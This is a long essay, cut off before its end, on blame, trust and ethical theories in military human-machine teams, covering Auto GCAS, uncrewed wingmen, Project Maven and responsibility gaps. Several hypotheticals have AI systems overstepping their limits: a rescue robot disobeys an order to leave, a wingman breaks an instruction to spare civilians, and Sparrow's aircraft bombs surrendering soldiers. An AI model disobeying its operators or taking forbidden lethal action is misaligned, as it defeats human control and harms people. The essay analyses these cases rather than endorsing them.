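# Blame, trust repair and human preferences in military human-machine teams

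## Military human-machine teams and the ethical theories applied to them

A military human-machine team consists of one or more people and one or more machines that depend on each other to do a shared task. The machine may be an aircraft, a ground robot or software with no body. In *What, Why and When?*, a study for the Swiss defence ministry's technology centre, Rickli, Mantellassi and Ladetto (2024) trace armed forces' interest in these teams to heavy losses of troops and equipment in recent wars, the volume of battlefield data, and the hope that autonomous machines will keep working where radio links fail. As a reason for keeping people involved, they say that AI systems still failed in surprising ways and that armed forces have little incentive to field a weapon whose behaviour they cannot predict.

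When a machine takes part in decisions about killing, people may ask whether it acted rightly, who deserves blame if it did not, and whether to trust it again, as they would with a soldier. Lyons, Hobbs and colleagues (2023) argued in *Responsible (use of) AI* that ethical theories made for humans transfer badly to such machines. They work at the US Air Force Research Laboratory, and their paper deals mainly with military systems.

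### Teams, tools and autonomous weapons

Researchers took the word "team" from the study of people. *Foundational concepts in person-machine teaming* (Greenberg and Marble, 2023) starts from a standard definition of a team as two or more people who interact, adapt to each other and work toward a shared goal, each with a particular role. A tool such as a laser rangefinder has no role in this sense, because it gives the same reading whatever the soldier is trying to do. A teammate changes its part of the work when the soldier's plan changes.

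Calling a machine a teammate affects some of the ways people behave toward it. Greenberg and Marble describe an experiment by Walliser and colleagues in which participants worked with either a human or an autonomous system, and either collaborated with this partner or directed it like a tool. Those who collaborated sent more messages about the task, and they sent as many to the machine as to the human. Participants sent acknowledgements and messages about performance only to humans.

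Researchers disagree about how much a machine must do to count as a teammate. Rickli and colleagues use a scale from tool to collaborator to teammate, and count a machine as a teammate only if it shares its human partner's understanding of the situation, communicates in both directions and can hand tasks back and forth. They concluded in February 2024 that no such team was yet in operation, partly because of limits on AI problem-solving that have since eased. Chen, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming*, define teaming more loosely, as a partnership that pursues a shared objective through interaction and communication, in which the machine may have little autonomy. The looser definition suits questions of blame and trust better, because those questions arise as soon as a person depends on the machine's part of the work.

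A fully autonomous weapon chooses its targets without a human. The U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), a bill now before Congress, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can identify, select or engage targets without further human intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that a human operator has already selected, although its software may find, track and rank them beforehand. Under the bill, a weapon that a human supervises and can override is still autonomous, which surprises people who take the word to mean "unsupervised". Such confusions are common, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*.

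### Three examples

The automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) takes control of an F-16 fighter to prevent it from crashing into the ground. Pilots can lose consciousness in hard turns or lose their sense of which way is up. According to *Auto GCAS*, a page by Lockheed Martin, which developed the system with NASA and the Air Force Research Laboratory, 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths come from flying a controllable aircraft into the ground. The software continually calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled its wings level and pulled up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity, and compares this path with a digital map of the terrain. When it is almost too late for that manoeuvre, the software overrides the pilot's commands and performs it. The pilot can still pull harder than 5 g or switch the system off.

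Auto GCAS is usually credited with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since 2014. The head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli branch said "at least" that many in December 2026, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). Lyons and colleagues gave the same numbers three years earlier, so either the system has saved no more F-16s since then or the company has not updated its count. The figure also excludes other aircraft, such as an F-22 whose pilot the system saved in June 2020, as described in Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet*. Israel will now install the system on its F-16s, and the US Navy will install it on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS*.

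An uncrewed wingman is an aircraft that flies alongside a crewed fighter and takes over part of its mission. One design, the Kratos XQ-58A Valkyrie, first flew beside crewed aircraft under AI control in October 2023. Rickli and colleagues consider such aircraft much more than tools but less than teammates. In more advanced tests, algorithms flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, in close combat trials against a human pilot in 2023 and 2024, and Bailey (2026), in *Lockheed Martin Demonstrates AI-Controlled Fighter Intercept*, reports several AI-flown intercepts of a crewed jet. A prototype wingman, the YFQ-42, crashed in April 2026. In Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*, the manufacturer's president blamed a newly designed autopilot.

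Project Maven, a Pentagon programme, uses algorithms to detect, sort and flag objects of interest in surveillance footage. It is a decision-support system, meaning software that gathers, ranks or recommends options while a human formally decides. Rickli and colleagues consider Maven closer to a tool than a teammate, because it does nothing outside its assigned task and cannot take over work from its users. It can still influence a decision to strike, because an analyst with thousands of hours of footage will mostly look at what the software flags.

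### Decision roles and the loop

These systems differ in their decision role, the part a machine has in a decision. Military writers often describe the same differences by saying whether the human is in, on or out of the loop.

| Decision role | Human's position | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying information | In the loop: a human must approve each action | Software flags a vehicle in drone footage |
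| Recommending | In the loop | Software puts one target at the top of a list |
| Acting unless vetoed | On the loop: a human can only supervise and veto | Auto GCAS pulls up an F-16 |
| Acting alone | Out of the loop: no human takes part once the system is running | A weapon selects and attacks targets without a radio link |

The phrases describe what a human is permitted to do, which can differ from what happens in practice. An F-16 pilot is formally on the loop, but the system is needed most when the pilot has fainted and cannot veto its actions. An officer who approves a recommended target is formally in the loop, but Rickli and colleagues cite research in which people deferred more to machines as situations became more stressful and hurried. Such deference is a form of automation bias, which means accepting a machine's output with too little checking. The human's role can also change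 mid-mission. If an enemy jams the link to a supervised weapon, the supervisor is out of the loop, so the Senate bill would forbid uncrewed weapons to select and engage new targets after losing contact.

Official policy does not specify whether a human must be in or on the loop. Under the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, last revised in January 2023, designers must allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Cove, an Australian Army website, lists this alongside the British phrase "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's "appropriate levels of judgment and care". What is appropriate depends on the weapon and the setting. The American directive exempts systems that are not weapons, which excludes Auto GCAS and may exclude software that only advises planners.

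### Three ethical theories

A machine's decision role defines what it may do, but judging whether it acted rightly requires a moral standard. Lyons and colleagues draw theirs from three ethical traditions.

Virtue ethics is based on the agent's character. An act is good if it comes from traits such as courage, honesty and restraint, and a single act matters partly as evidence of whether the agent has them.

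Under deontology, an act is right or wrong in itself, depending on whether it respects duties and rights. So some acts are wrong even when they would do more good than harm, such as deliberately killing a prisoner to frighten an enemy into surrender.

According to consequentialism, the right act is the one with the best results for everyone affected. Utilitarianism, its best-known version, measures results by total well-being.

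Suppose a commander orders an uncrewed wingman to destroy an air-defence battery and spare the civilians who live beside it. The aircraft's software selects an attack that destroys the battery, which was about to shoot down a transport aircraft with forty soldiers aboard, but also kills six people in the nearest house. A consequentialist who looks only at these numbers would approve. A deontologist would object that the attack broke an explicit instruction and killed people whom the attacker had a duty to protect. A virtue ethicist would ask whether the attacker was callous, reckless or merely unlucky. A human pilot's hesitation, remorse and past conduct would help answer this. Software offers little comparable evidence, so the virtue ethicist would soon turn to the people who built the aircraft and sent it.

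Even the choice of theory is open to dispute. Schelble and colleagues ran an experiment about a similar strike, in which an AI caused heavy collateral damage after its team was ordered to avoid it. Lyons and colleagues class this as a violation of virtue ethics, but calling it a breach of duty is at least as natural, since the AI disregarded an order.

### The Pentagon's five principles

Armed forces have usually preferred lists of principles to moral theories. On 24 February 2020, the US Department of Defense adopted five principles for AI, under which its systems should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Under the first, people should "exercise appropriate levels of judgment and care", as quoted in Associated Press' *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using AI in war* (2020). Under the others, developers should reduce unintended bias, staff should be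 able to understand and audit a system, developers should test it for defined uses, and operators should be able to switch it off if it misbehaves. Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 revision of the weapons directive required new weapons programmes to follow ethical principles but set no major new limits on what they could build.

Their standing in 2026 is weaker. In January the department, which now calls itself the Department of War, issued an AI strategy that does not mention ethical use, according to Defense One (2026). In a speech the same day, Secretary Pete Hegseth announced, "Gone are the days of equitable AI". Lopez's *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports that he redefined responsible AI as "objectively truthful" AI that the department employs securely and within the law. The Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push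 to become an 'AI-first fighting force'* reports that AI companies have agreed in contracts to "lawful operational use" of their products.

None of this formally repeals the old list, and parts of it remain under other names. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), a presidential memorandum of June 2026 calls for robust, steerable and controllable systems with clear lines of accountability. Those demands overlap with "reliable", "governable" and the older sense of "responsible"; "equitable" is the principle that has clearly lost its backing. The Senate bill would go further by requiring weapons to follow the 2020 principles "as in effect on January 1, 2025", so later revisions would not apply.

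### The challenges of applying human ethics to machines

Lyons and colleagues endorsed the five principles as goals but found them hard to apply to a particular technology. They also worried that the phrase "responsible AI" can suggest that the machine has the duty to behave well. They preferred "responsible use of AI", which places the duty on the whole human-machine system. Their proposed remedies range from better training to automatic limits on a system's output. Their argument covers only machines that have no social awareness and inherit their makers' values. That restriction matters more now that the department gives its staff general-purpose chatbots, which can at least state a rule of conduct and apply it to a case.

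They credit much of their list of challenges to Pflanzer and colleagues (2022), who examined whether the agent-deed-consequence model, which combines the three theories, could guide machines.

One challenge is that people prefer humans to make moral decisions, in driving and medicine as well as in war. This preference can persist even after people have seen an algorithm do better, a tendency psychologists call algorithm aversion.

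Virtue and intention are also hard to judge in a machine. People judge the trustworthiness of others by their ability, benevolence and integrity. They tend to expect more ability from a machine than from a person and to forgive its errors less. Benevolence is harder to establish. Lyons and colleagues imagine a rescue robot that announces a wish to help a victim but then passes by, because it must follow a programmed route and has not been given the authority to stop.

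Blame here means a negative moral judgment, not just a finding of cause. It is hard to assign when a programmer, an operator and a commander have each contributed to a machine's error. People may also rate an accident as more severe when a machine caused it. The question of blame has since arisen in a real case, the US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026.

Trust is the willingness to be vulnerable to what another agent does. Every agent eventually fails, and Lyons and colleagues think that whether trust can be repaired depends on the kind of failure. A performance violation is a failure of competence, such as a missed target. A moral violation breaches a norm about how to treat others, and they doubt that a machine can repair trust after one by offering an apology or a denial.

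These difficulties affect one another, although Lyons and colleagues list them separately and do not test the links. In the wingman case, people who wanted a human to choose the target may blame the commander for delegating that choice, in addition to any blame for the six deaths. How much they blame the aircraft depends on whether they think it acted intentionally or only malfunctioned. That judgement also affects trust, because a faulty sensor can be replaced, but a machine that seems indifferent to civilians will look dangerous on every later flight. Pilots who no longer trust the aircraft will then want a human in the role even more than before.

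Auto GCAS causes little of this. The pilot has strong reason to want the machine in its role, and an unnecessary pull-up is a failure of competence that rarely hurts a bystander.

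## Judging a machine's character, actions and results

Auto GCAS performs one manoeuvre for one purpose, so engineers can build it without settling any moral dispute. An uncrewed wingman that can attack an air-defence battery in several ways needs a method for comparing them, because one attack may be more likely to succeed while another puts fewer civilians at risk. In *Ethics in Human-AI Teaming*, Pflanzer and colleagues propose a method that combines all three ethical theories, so its difficulties show where each theory fits a machine badly.

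### The agent-deed-consequence model

The agent-deed-consequence model began as an account of how people make moral judgments. People consider the character of whoever acted (the agent), the act itself (the deed) and what came of it (the consequence). Virtue ethics supplies the standard for the agent, deontology for the deed and consequentialism for the consequence. The model predicts a positive judgment when all three components are positive and a negative one when some or all are negative.

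Pflanzer and colleagues turn this account into a formula for software. The machine scores each possible course of action from 1 to 5 on agent (A), deed (D) and consequence (C). A programmer or user gives each component a weight (W), and the moral value M of the course of action is the weighted sum:

M = (A × W_A) + (D × W_D) + (C × W_C), where W_A + W_D + W_C = 1

M cannot exceed 5, and the machine should prefer the course of action with the highest total. The formula only evaluates options, so other software must generate them.

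Their example is a rescue robot in a partly collapsed building. The robot finds a conscious person with a trapped leg and an unconscious person with a head wound. Two more victims lie deeper inside, but the robot cannot detect them. The rest of the building could fall at any moment.

In what may be called a forced exit, the robot amputates without asking and carries both people out. In an obedient exit, it gets consent for the amputation and says there may be more victims, but leaves when the conscious person orders it to. In both cases, two people live and the two deeper inside die. In a continued search, the robot gets consent, ignores the order to leave, finds the other two and brings all four out alive.

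| Course of action | A | D | C | M with weights 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | M with weights 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | M with weights 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced exit | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3.6 | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| Obedient exit | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3.9 | 3.6 | 4.4 |
| Continued search | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4.4 | 4.6 | 4.2 |

The weights are in the order agent, deed, consequence. Pflanzer and colleagues calculate totals for the first two sets, and the continued search scores higher under both. They do not consider the last set, which gives most of the weight to the agent's character. Under that set, the obedient exit scores higher.

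Compared with the obedient exit, the continued search scores one point less for the agent, two points more for the consequence and the same for the deed, so its total is higher by 2W_C − W_A. If the agent weight (W_A) is more than twice the consequence weight (W_C), this difference is negative and the ranking reverses, meaning the robot should obey and leave two people behind.

So the choice of weights can decide who lives. Pflanzer and colleagues regard adjustable weights as an advantage, because people with different moral views could use the same software without first agreeing on a theory. But those people would then disagree about the weights. In a military team, the manufacturer, a higher command or the officer in charge of the mission could set them. A manufacturer cannot foresee every mission. The officer knows the mission best but could choose weights that favour the attack he or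 she already prefers. It seems best for a higher command to set and record the weights in advance, since investigators could later compare them with what the machine did.

Another problem with adding up the components is that a good enough result can make up for a forbidden act. Suppose an action scores 5 for agent and consequence but 1 for deed. With weights of 0.2 for agent, 0.2 for deed and 0.6 for consequence, it totals 4.2, well above either exit. A deontologist would reject that ranking, and the act would also be negative under the original model because one component is negative. The law of armed conflict forbids deliberate attacks on civilians whatever the military gain. Weapon software would therefore have to discard unlawful options before calculating totals.

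The scores are no better justified than the weights. Pflanzer and colleagues call the scores "arbitrary" and offer no scale for assigning them. They give the deed a 4 whether or not the victim agreed to the amputation, although many people would consider consent decisive. If the deed in the forced exit scored 2 instead of 4, the total under the first set of weights would fall from 3.6 to 3.0. They also count disobedience against the agent, though it could as easily count against the deed.

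Pflanzer and colleagues acknowledge a further difficulty with the consequence score, which is that nobody knows an action's results when choosing it. Human raters can score the results afterwards to evaluate the machine, but to use the score in choosing an action, the machine has to predict them. The continued search scored 5 because it succeeded. Suppose it would succeed with probability p, and otherwise the building would collapse and kill everyone, for a score of 1. The expected consequence score is then 1 + 4p. If the obedient exit keeps its score of 3, the search has the higher total only when p is above about 0.69 under the first set of weights, or 0.58 under the second. The robot in the example cannot tell whether anyone is left to find, so it has little basis for estimating p.

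### Character and the expectation of perfection

Scoring the agent requires someone to judge the machine's character, but in practice people judge machines mostly by competence. Pflanzer and colleagues report that benevolence and integrity affect trust in machines much less than competence does, perhaps because most experiments give a machine no chance to show either.

Competence is hard to use as a measure of a machine's virtue, because people may hold machines to a different standard than humans. Psychologists use the term "perfect automation schema" for the belief that automation should work almost flawlessly and that any error means it has failed completely. Some people hold this belief much more strongly than others. Lyons and colleagues connect it with four differences that Madhavan and Wiegmann described in 2007 between how people view machines and humans: people expect more of machines,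 forgive their errors less, assume that they always perform in the same way while humans vary, and judge them by performance but judge humans by relationships.

If this is right, a pilot and an aircraft with identical records would receive different scores for character.

The evidence for the contrasts is mixed. *Automation Biases in Human-Robot Trust Interactions* (Alarcon, 2021) summarises Air Force Research Laboratory studies in which people worked with either a human or a robot partner. After a trust violation, perceived trustworthiness fell more for robots than for humans, but only in some conditions. Failures of ability had much stronger effects than failures of benevolence or integrity.

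*The (Im)perfect Automation Schema* describes an experiment in which participants received advice from a human expert, an AI or a human novice. The advice was perfect at first, then flawed, then perfect again. Participants trusted the expert most, the AI less and the novice least. Trust fell after the errors, then recovered, and participants forgave all three advisers equally. Whether people expect more of a machine may therefore depend on which human they compare it with. An uncrewed wingman does the work of a trained pilot, so the human expert is the closer comparison.

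The size of an error also matters. The University at Buffalo's *Building trust in artificial intelligence* (2025) describes research in which users tended to forgive an AI's small mistakes, especially if they had heard that it was competent. A major mistake destroyed their trust, and favourable descriptions of the AI did not restore it. These findings contradict the idea that people treat every error as total failure, but they are less reassuring for weapons, whose errors can kill.

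People can even mistake a machine's error for a virtue. In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, an experiment with more than 1,300 teachers, participants were less likely to correct an unfairly harsh grade if they thought an AI had given it. PsyPost reports that teachers seemed to take the harshness as a sign of rigour, and that their belief in the AI's ability and responsibility explained over half of the effect. When the AI was too lenient, teachers considered it less competent, less fair and less well-meaning, and they overruled it. Officers may react differently from teachers, but they could conceivably come to see an overly aggressive targeting system as thorough.

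People's abilities tend to go together, so inferring a lasting trait from a single act works tolerably well for them. A pilot who cannot tell a bus from a tank, for example, is probably unfit for harder tasks too. But software can fail at something a child could do and still outperform experts at other tasks. *Human Learning about AI* (2024) reports laboratory experiments in which people judged an AI's overall performance from its failures on tasks that humans find easy and its successes on tasks that humans find hard. This distorted their expectations and could lead them to make poor choices about when to use the AI.

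Other misleading cues have little to do with performance. Pflanzer and colleagues cite research in which people saw male-looking robots as more capable of acting independently than female-looking ones. They also describe an experiment by Robinette and colleagues in which participants followed an emergency robot along routes that did not lead to an exit, even though the robot had made obvious mistakes and the exits were clearly marked. To judge a machine's competence, a commander should therefore rely on test results for the same task under similar conditions and give little weight to impressions of its character.

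*Who Is Responsible When Human-AI Collaboration Fails?* (Gonzalez, Amo and Smith, 2026) reports a small study in which people who expected perfection blamed a human analyst less and the AI more.

### Stated intentions and the authority to act on them

Many deontologists judge an act partly by the intention behind it. For them, a pilot who deliberately bombs a house differs morally from one who aims at an artillery battery and hits the house by accident, even if the same people die. Investigators can question a pilot about intent, but with a machine, observers mostly have to rely on what its makers say it is for.

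Lyons and other colleagues tested such statements in two experiments on a security robot. In *Trusting Autonomous Security Robots* (2021), 320 participants watched a video of a robot checking visitors' credentials. The robot admitted visitors whose credentials it could verify and told others to return to a checkpoint. It used a nonlethal weapon on one of the three visitors, who was working with the researchers. The eight conditions combined two levels of reliability with four statements about the robot's social intent. Reliability affected trust and perceived trustworthiness, while the stated intent affected perceived trustworthiness. According to the review *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, participants believed most in the robot's benevolence and integrity when its stated intent was self-sacrifice.

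*The Role of Decision Authority and Stated Social Intent* (2022) also considered whether the robot was free to act on its intentions. The researchers recruited 340 participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and varied the robot's intent and its decision authority. Participants trusted a benevolent robot more than a self-protective one. The intent appeared to matter most when the robot had discretion over how to carry it out. Pflanzer and colleagues describe the contrast as between a robot in full control of its actions and one that a human operates remotely. It makes sense for intent to matter less in the second case, because the robot can only do what its operator tells it.

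If the result holds for military machines, people would care least about intention when software only supplies information and most when a machine acts alone, which is when humans have the least control over it. The experiments give only limited support for this, since participants judged a robot from a brief video or description and never worked with it. In both experiments, participants were also more favourable to using the robot in military settings than in public ones.

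A more basic objection is that the machine has no intentions. *Human–Autonomy Teaming* cites the view that people who call automation benevolent are judging its designer. On this view, a statement that a robot will sacrifice itself to protect a visitor is a promise by the manufacturer. Engineers can test that promise by checking whether the robot accepts damage to avoid injuring someone. They can also check whether the software enforces particular duties, such as never firing at a person who has surrendered. This makes part of deontology usable for machines, although it leaves out the agent's reasons for respecting the duty.

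Friendly language can still help a team work together. Pflanzer and colleagues cite an experiment in which benevolent messages from an autonomous wingman reduced participants' workload and made them feel more like part of a team. Lyons and colleagues warn that the software must pursue the goals it announces, or its partners may conclude that it is trying to exploit them.

### When the same result counts differently

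Consequentialism seems easier to apply to machines because an analyst can count deaths and damage without knowing anyone's character or intentions. But surveys about self-driving cars suggest that people consider an accident more severe when a machine caused it, which could make their assessment of the results unfair.

This bias would change the totals that the agent-deed-consequence formula produces. If raters give an attack that kills six civilians a 3 for consequence when a human pilot carried it out, but a 2 when software did, the software's total will be lower by the consequence weight. That weight is 0.4 or 0.6 in Pflanzer and colleagues' examples, which is more than the total changes when an agent asks a victim's permission and obeys him instead of doing neither. Raters could avoid the problem by scoring the harm before they learn who or what caused it.

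There is also a legitimate reason to treat a machine's error as more serious. If a faulty program flies every aircraft in a fleet, any of them could repeat the mistake. A consequentialist should consider this future risk when deciding whether to keep using the software, but not when scoring the six deaths, which are equally bad whether a human or a machine caused them.

### Moral competence in machines

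Lyons and colleagues place the ethical duty on the whole human-machine system mainly because judging an act often requires knowing the situation, the people involved, their culture's values and how those values change with circumstances. In 2023 they considered AI poorly suited to judging such context.

Lyons and colleagues limit their argument to machines without social awareness. These belong to the operational level, the lowest of three in a classification by the computer scientist Virginia Dignum. At the next level, the functional, a machine can recognise morally relevant features of a situation and respond to them under programmed rules. At the highest level, an artificial moral agent would also reflect on its own conduct. Lyons and colleagues left out the two higher levels because they considered them technically immature.

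Because of this limit, they propose that developers publish a trained model's strengths, limitations and possible biases, so that commanders can tell whether it suits a mission. People and machines would train together so that each team learns where its machine tends to fail. Designers would also add run-time assurance, separate software that monitors a model's inputs or outputs and changes them when necessary. On a wingman, such software might block any attack whose predicted blast area includes a hospital. Auto GCAS works in a similar way.

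Malle and Scheutz argued in 2014 for giving robots some moral competence. According to Pflanzer and colleagues, this would require a robot, together with its human partner, to have norms and a language for discussing them, moral cognition and emotion, and the ability to make moral judgments, act on them and communicate about morality. In *Why and How Robots Should Say No*, Briggs, Williams and colleagues examine one part of this programme, how a robot should word its refusal of an order. Unlike silent disobedience, as in the continued search, a refusal gives the human a chance to correct the robot or withdraw the order.

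Lyons and colleagues partly agree. They accept that a robot could recognise and discuss norms within a narrow task, and cite an experiment in which a robot departed from its operator's plan but kept its ability rating by explaining what it had observed. They doubt this could work more broadly, because a robot that knows the rules of a checkpoint may not understand a funeral procession approaching the checkpoint. The disagreement is therefore mainly about how widely a machine can recognise which norms apply, and neither position requires the machine to be conscious.

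The language models of 2025 and 2026 weaken the premise that AI lacks a grasp of context. A general-purpose model can read an order, the rules of engagement and a description of a village, and explain how they bear on one another. *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, by the software company Kitware, describes a military application. Kitware contributed to In the Moment, a programme of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA on automated decisions in situations such as battlefield triage. Kitware's software uses language models to match the decisions of particular people. The company reports that it did this better than baseline models and received higher trust ratings.

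This suggests that moral weights could also be inferred from the choices of a trusted medic. But the medic's choices may be wrong, and two good medics may disagree. A trust rating also measures how people regard a decision, which may not reflect how well the machine assessed the situation.

The claim that AI cannot consider context is no longer true in general, though it still applies to much narrower systems, such as an image classifier that only labels vehicles. Even a capable model can use only the context it receives. If nobody tells it that a warehouse has become a shelter, and its sensors cannot detect this, it may reason correctly and still recommend a terrible strike. The case for responsible use now rests less on machines' inability to follow moral rules than on the need for people to check the information machines receive, test the machines and answer for the results.

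### Commanders' practical wisdom

That case assumes that commanders will remain able to judge a machine's advice. Ringquist and Thompson (2026), who both teach at the US Army Command and General Staff School, argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases* that relying on AI could gradually erode this ability. They base their argument on Aristotle's idea of practical wisdom (phronesis), the capacity to see what matters morally in a particular situation and decide well.

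Aristotle held that people acquire good character through practice, becoming brave by acting bravely. Ringquist and Thompson infer that officers learn moral judgment by deliberating, and that habitually deferring to a machine also shapes their character. An officer who usually accepts a machine's recommendation gets less practice in noticing when it is wrong. They call the result "moral deskilling" and believe it could occur even if the machine makes better decisions than the officer would have made alone. They also mention akrasia, Aristotle's term for weakness of will, because an officer under pressure may be tempted to accept a quick answer without deliberating.

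Speed makes this more likely. Ringquist and Thompson point to Israel's use of AI in Gaza, where by late 2023 a decision on a recommended target reportedly took twenty seconds or less, with a reputed error rate of ten percent. At that pace, an officer could handle 180 recommendations in an hour. They offer the case only as evidence of how much faster AI has made such decisions, and do not claim that Israeli officers lost their moral judgment.

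Their argument is philosophical, and they present no measurements of commanders' judgment before and after using AI. The experiment with teachers shows that people may defer to a machine's error, but deferring once does not establish a lasting loss of skill. Researchers could test for such a loss by training some officers with AI and others without it, then having both groups decide the same difficult cases unaided.

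AI could also improve judgment. A system that presented the strongest objections to a planned strike might make an officer deliberate more. Ringquist and Thompson say that an officer who ignores a useful tool may lack prudence, but they are most concerned about systems that hide how they reach their recommendations. They recommend that officers practise planning with and without AI, since they will sometimes have to work without it.

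## Who can be responsible when a machine contributes to wrongful harm

Practice in planning without AI may help officers notice bad advice, but some will still approve a recommendation that kills the wrong people. Suppose a decision-support system recommends an attack on a building in farm country. Drone footage shows trucks delivering long metal tubes there at night, and the software rates the building 91 percent likely to be a rocket store. An officer looks at the rating and two still images for ninety seconds, then approves the strike. It kills nine mechanics. The building was a workshop that repaired irrigation pumps, and the tubes were pipes. The supplier had trained the software mostly on footage of cities, and the commander had ordered each officer to decide on forty recommendations an hour.

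### Cause, blame, accountability and liability

People who ask who was responsible for the nine deaths may mean any of four things.

| Relation to the harm | Meaning | In the workshop strike |
|---|---|---|
| Causing it | Contributing to what happened | The software, officer, commander and supplier, and even the drivers who delivered the pipes |
| Being blameworthy | Deserving a negative moral judgment for an act or omission | The officer, if a careful officer would have asked for more evidence; the commander, if the pace left no time to ask |
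| Being accountable | Owing others an explanation | The officer, commander and supplier, even if none of them did anything wrong |
| Being legally liable | Facing a penalty or a duty to pay compensation | Depends on the law; the state may owe compensation even if no individual committed a crime |

A person can be accountable without being blameworthy. In *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, Himmelreich (2019) describes a mountain-rescue commander who sends rangers to save an injured climber. Everyone knows the rescue is risky, and both the climber and a ranger die. The commander has to explain the decision and perhaps apologise, which Himmelreich calls being "answerable", but deserves blame only if negligent or reckless.

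Conversely, someone may clearly deserve blame while part of the explanation is missing. Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, distinguish gaps in culpability from gaps in accountability, which can arise when nobody can explain how a complex system reached its output. If engineers cannot work out why the software gave the workshop 91 percent, the mechanics' families will never get a full explanation, even if the officer was plainly careless.

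Software can also make decisions easier to explain, because it can record which images an officer opened and which options the officer rejected. In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, a chapter published in May 2026, Filler calls this traceability and warns against confusing it with accountability, since a log is only evidence and a person still has to answer for the decision.

### Conditions of blameworthiness

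Philosophers usually hold that people deserve blame for a harm only if they had agency, control and knowledge.

*Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (Nyholm, 2017) describes several levels of agency. A simple robot that searches a room for objects of a certain shape and moves them into a bucket already pursues a goal. A self-driving car also follows rules and defers to a supervisor. A responsible agent can also understand criticism of its conduct and either defend that conduct or change it. Nyholm excluded the cars of 2017 from responsible agency partly because they could not discuss their reasons. Language models now can, at least in words, so the case for excluding all machines needs a different basis.

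Control means being able to affect what happens. Kneer and Christen imagine a driver whose car loses a wheel. She does not deserve blame for the crash if she drove responsibly, had the car checked regularly and could not have foreseen the fault. Control also requires an acceptable alternative. The officer in the workshop case could have rejected the recommendation or asked for more images, but neither option would have been acceptable if the commander punished anyone who fell behind.

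The knowledge condition covers what people should have known as well as what they did know. If the army's own map labelled the building a workshop, the officer should have checked it. If ninety seconds was too short to do so, the commander bears more of the fault.

Walker-Munro and Assaad (2022), in *The Guilty (Silicon) Mind*, apply similar conditions to military human-machine teams and treat them as matters of degree. For example, a soldier working with a machine in combat may have much less freedom to choose than an administrator working with one in an office.

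### The responsibility-gap argument

A responsibility gap occurs when a machine contributes to a wrongful harm and no one can fairly be held responsible for it. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) introduced the idea by contrasting learning machines with ordinary ones. The maker of an ordinary machine specifies what it will do, and an operator who uses it as specified accepts responsibility for the results. For example, the owner of a candle is responsible if it burns down a house during normal use, but the manufacturer is responsible if it explodes.

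A machine that learns during use upsets this division, because neither its maker nor its operator can predict everything it will do. Matthias imagines a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will eventually reach a minimum, but could not have predicted this particular wait.

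Matthias gives two technical reasons for this. A neural network stores what it has learned as numerical weights, which programmers cannot read as a list of rules. And a system that learns by trial and error has to make some errors to improve.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied the problem to war. He imagines an aircraft controlled by an advanced AI that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It has not malfunctioned or misunderstood its orders. It may have calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much, or it may have wanted to frighten other soldiers. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime. Sparrow considers who could be responsible instead and rejects each candidate:

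1. The programmer could not foresee the act. Negligent programmers would deserve blame, but careful ones may have warned buyers that the weapon could attack the wrong target. An autonomous weapon can also make choices that its makers did not predict. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.
2. The commander could not control the act. Officers who fire artillery accept the risk that shells will land off target, and they remain responsible if this happens. A weapon that chooses its own targets is different, because the commander's orders influence its choice but do not determine it.
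3. Nobody can punish the machine. Sparrow holds that responsibility requires the possibility of punishment, and that punishment requires suffering. People could damage a robot or withhold its wages, but they would have no reason to feel that they had wronged it if it turned out to be innocent.

If these are the only candidates, no one is responsible. Sparrow adds the moral premise that a war can be just only if someone can be responsible for the deaths in it. He considers this a minimal form of respect for the enemy, whose families are entitled to know who killed their relatives and why. He accepts that some deaths in war are accidents for which no one is to blame, and objects only to weapons that typically leave no one responsible. An army could hold the commander responsible in every case, but it would then sometimes punish officers for acts they could not control. Sparrow concludes that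 using such weapons is unethical. Matthias, by contrast, expected societies to keep using learning machines and called for changes in law and moral practice.

### Makers and the risks they create

A maker can deserve blame for creating or hiding a risk even if it did not foresee the particular harm. Matthias himself says that a lift manufacturer might be responsible for failing to disclose its product's dangers. Nyholm gives the example of a dangerous device controlled by a randomising algorithm. Nobody can predict what it will do, but anyone who knowingly uses it can be responsible for the harm it causes.

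In the workshop case, the supplier could not have predicted an attack on this building. But it knew that its training footage came mostly from cities, so it could have expected more errors in farm country. Sparrow would reply that the supplier is not to blame if it warned the army. In that case, though, the army accepted the risk, and its decision-makers are responsible.

The comparison with parents also fits poorly. Parents lose control over their adult children, whereas Nyholm points out that engineers may keep monitoring a military robot and updating its software. Engineers who do this still have some control over the robot.

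Some errors will still escape every reasonable test, and makers do not deserve blame for those. Matthias's argument applies best to machines that keep learning in the field. Testers can learn more about a weapon whose software does not change after testing, even if they cannot read its weights.

### Commanders and control

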